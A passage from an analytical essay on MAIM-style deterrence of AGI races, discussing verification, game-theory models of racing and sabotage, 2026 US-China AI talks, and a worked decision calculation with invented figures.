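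A state cannot fully adopt both approaches. MAIM works best if each side's projects remain exposed to the other, and Delaney notes that a supporter might oppose the highest level of computer security. But weak security also lets criminals and smaller states steal the models. Mueller makes the general point that no country can make its AI industry as safe as possible from attack and also leave it vulnerable to reassure others. Research on verification avoids this conflict because it would help under either approach.

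Verification may be harder than Hendrycks and Khoja hope. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two more contributors to the Perry World House collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would need access to code and data, which would expose commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI systems to have recognisable hardware or other markers. Such markers could reduce suspicion about weapons but would not reveal a civilian laboratory that had automated its own research.

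### What game models add

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a choice between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first.

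If its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. If the gain exceeds c, both countries race, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma without a risk of catastrophe. If c is larger, mutual restraint is stable once each country trusts the other to hold back.

For example, let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 0.2. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 60 = 18. With c at 10, both countries race. With c at 30, each would hold back if it expected the other to. Mutual racing is still stable, though, because a country whose rival is already accelerating incurs c whether or not it accelerates too.

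In a longer version of the model, the countries invest in round after round, and AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. Both also earn something from ordinary AI along the way. If they fix their strategies until AGI arrives, neither gains by abandoning mutual restraint as long as:

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

Here C is what a country earns per round when both hold back, and F is what it earns by racing alone. With the figures above and c at 10, the bracket equals 8. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, C must exceed F by more than 8. If the chance is only 10% per round, a difference of about 0.9 is enough. Cooperation is therefore easier to establish while AGI is still far off. However, C may not exceed F at all, since investors often reward the company that moves fastest. Countries that can respond to each other's past behaviour have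 another reason to hold back, because breaking the arrangement may lead to a permanent race.

The one-round game can be extended to include a threat of sabotage, which Abraham and colleagues leave out. Accelerating alone brings a net gain of 18 − 10 = 8. If sabotage would reduce the accelerating country's payoff by 40 in total, a 20% chance of it would cancel the gain. This is the best case for MAIM, but it assumes that sabotage never leads to war and that rivals never sabotage a project proceeding at the normal pace.

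Root's model focuses on sabotage and gives a less encouraging result. In its simplest form, the two countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each chooses to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons and the option of striking first makes the outcome worse. The result supports the prediction that states will resort to sabotage, but casts doubt on the recommendation that they rely on it to keep the peace.

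### The US-China talks

In late 2026 the two governments began to discuss some of these dangers directly. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they had held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington. During the visit they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that the dialogue would meet by November.

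An analyst who took the American name for the US-China AI talks literally might think the two countries were negotiating over minds far beyond human ability, when the subject could be any AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The American statement describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese one describes an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to this wording.

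Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the meeting.

An incident channel could help prevent retaliation for an accident. If a software fault shut down a Chinese data centre, American officials could quickly deny responsibility, and Chinese officials could ask questions before retaliating. Chinese officials might not believe the denial, since a saboteur would also deny involvement. Neither side would learn from the channel how far the other's research has advanced. MAIM would need agreed limits and a way to check them, and the talks are a long way from producing either, as participants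 have not defined superintelligence.

### The decision

The invented figures allow a comparison of the benefits and risks of relying on threats. Decisive leads with enough warning occur in 11.4 of 100 futures. If threats succeed politically in half of these, they prevent a decisive lead in 5.7. In the 74 futures without a decisive lead, threats can only cause unnecessary conflict. If a mistaken attack would do as much harm as a decisive lead, relying on threats is worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack in those 74 futures is below 7.7% (5.7 ÷ 74). At 2% a year, the cumulative chance passes that level after about four years of standoff.

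Doubling the chance of warning in a fast takeoff, from 0.3 to 0.6, raises the limit to nearly 12% and the acceptable length of the standoff to about six years. The calculation leaves out loss of control, which could justify disrupting a project that would never have given anyone a decisive lead. Someone who considers loss of control likely should count preventing it as an added benefit. A state that is already ahead should lower its estimate of the benefits, since many of the decisive leads would be its own.

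The real probabilities could differ greatly from these, but the main weakness of MAIM does not depend on the exact numbers. The proposal requires a takeoff fast enough to produce a decisive lead but slow enough for rivals to notice and respond. A government should not make its security depend on takeoff speed falling within that range. It should treat sabotage as a last resort, expect frightened rivals to consider it too, and put its main effort into earlier warning, verification and resilience. A reliable way to detect automated research within days would be the strongest reason to reconsider.

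### Checking someone else's assessment

The same steps can be used to judge another analyst's conclusion about MAIM or a similar proposal:

1. Does the assessment name the state making the decision and its other options?
2. Does it distinguish what states will probably do from what they should do?
3. Does it compare the length of the takeoff with the time a rival needs to notice, decide and act?
4. Does it specify a pathway, and show that losing hardware would delay the project for long enough?
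5. Does it explain how a lead would overcome nuclear weapons, or rely instead on the danger of losing control?
6. Does each probability state what it assumes, and do the totals still agree when fast and slow takeoffs are worked out separately?
7. Does it count attacks on harmless projects as well as successful threats?
8. Does it test the alternatives against the same takeoffs and pathways?
9. Does it say which single change would reverse its advice?
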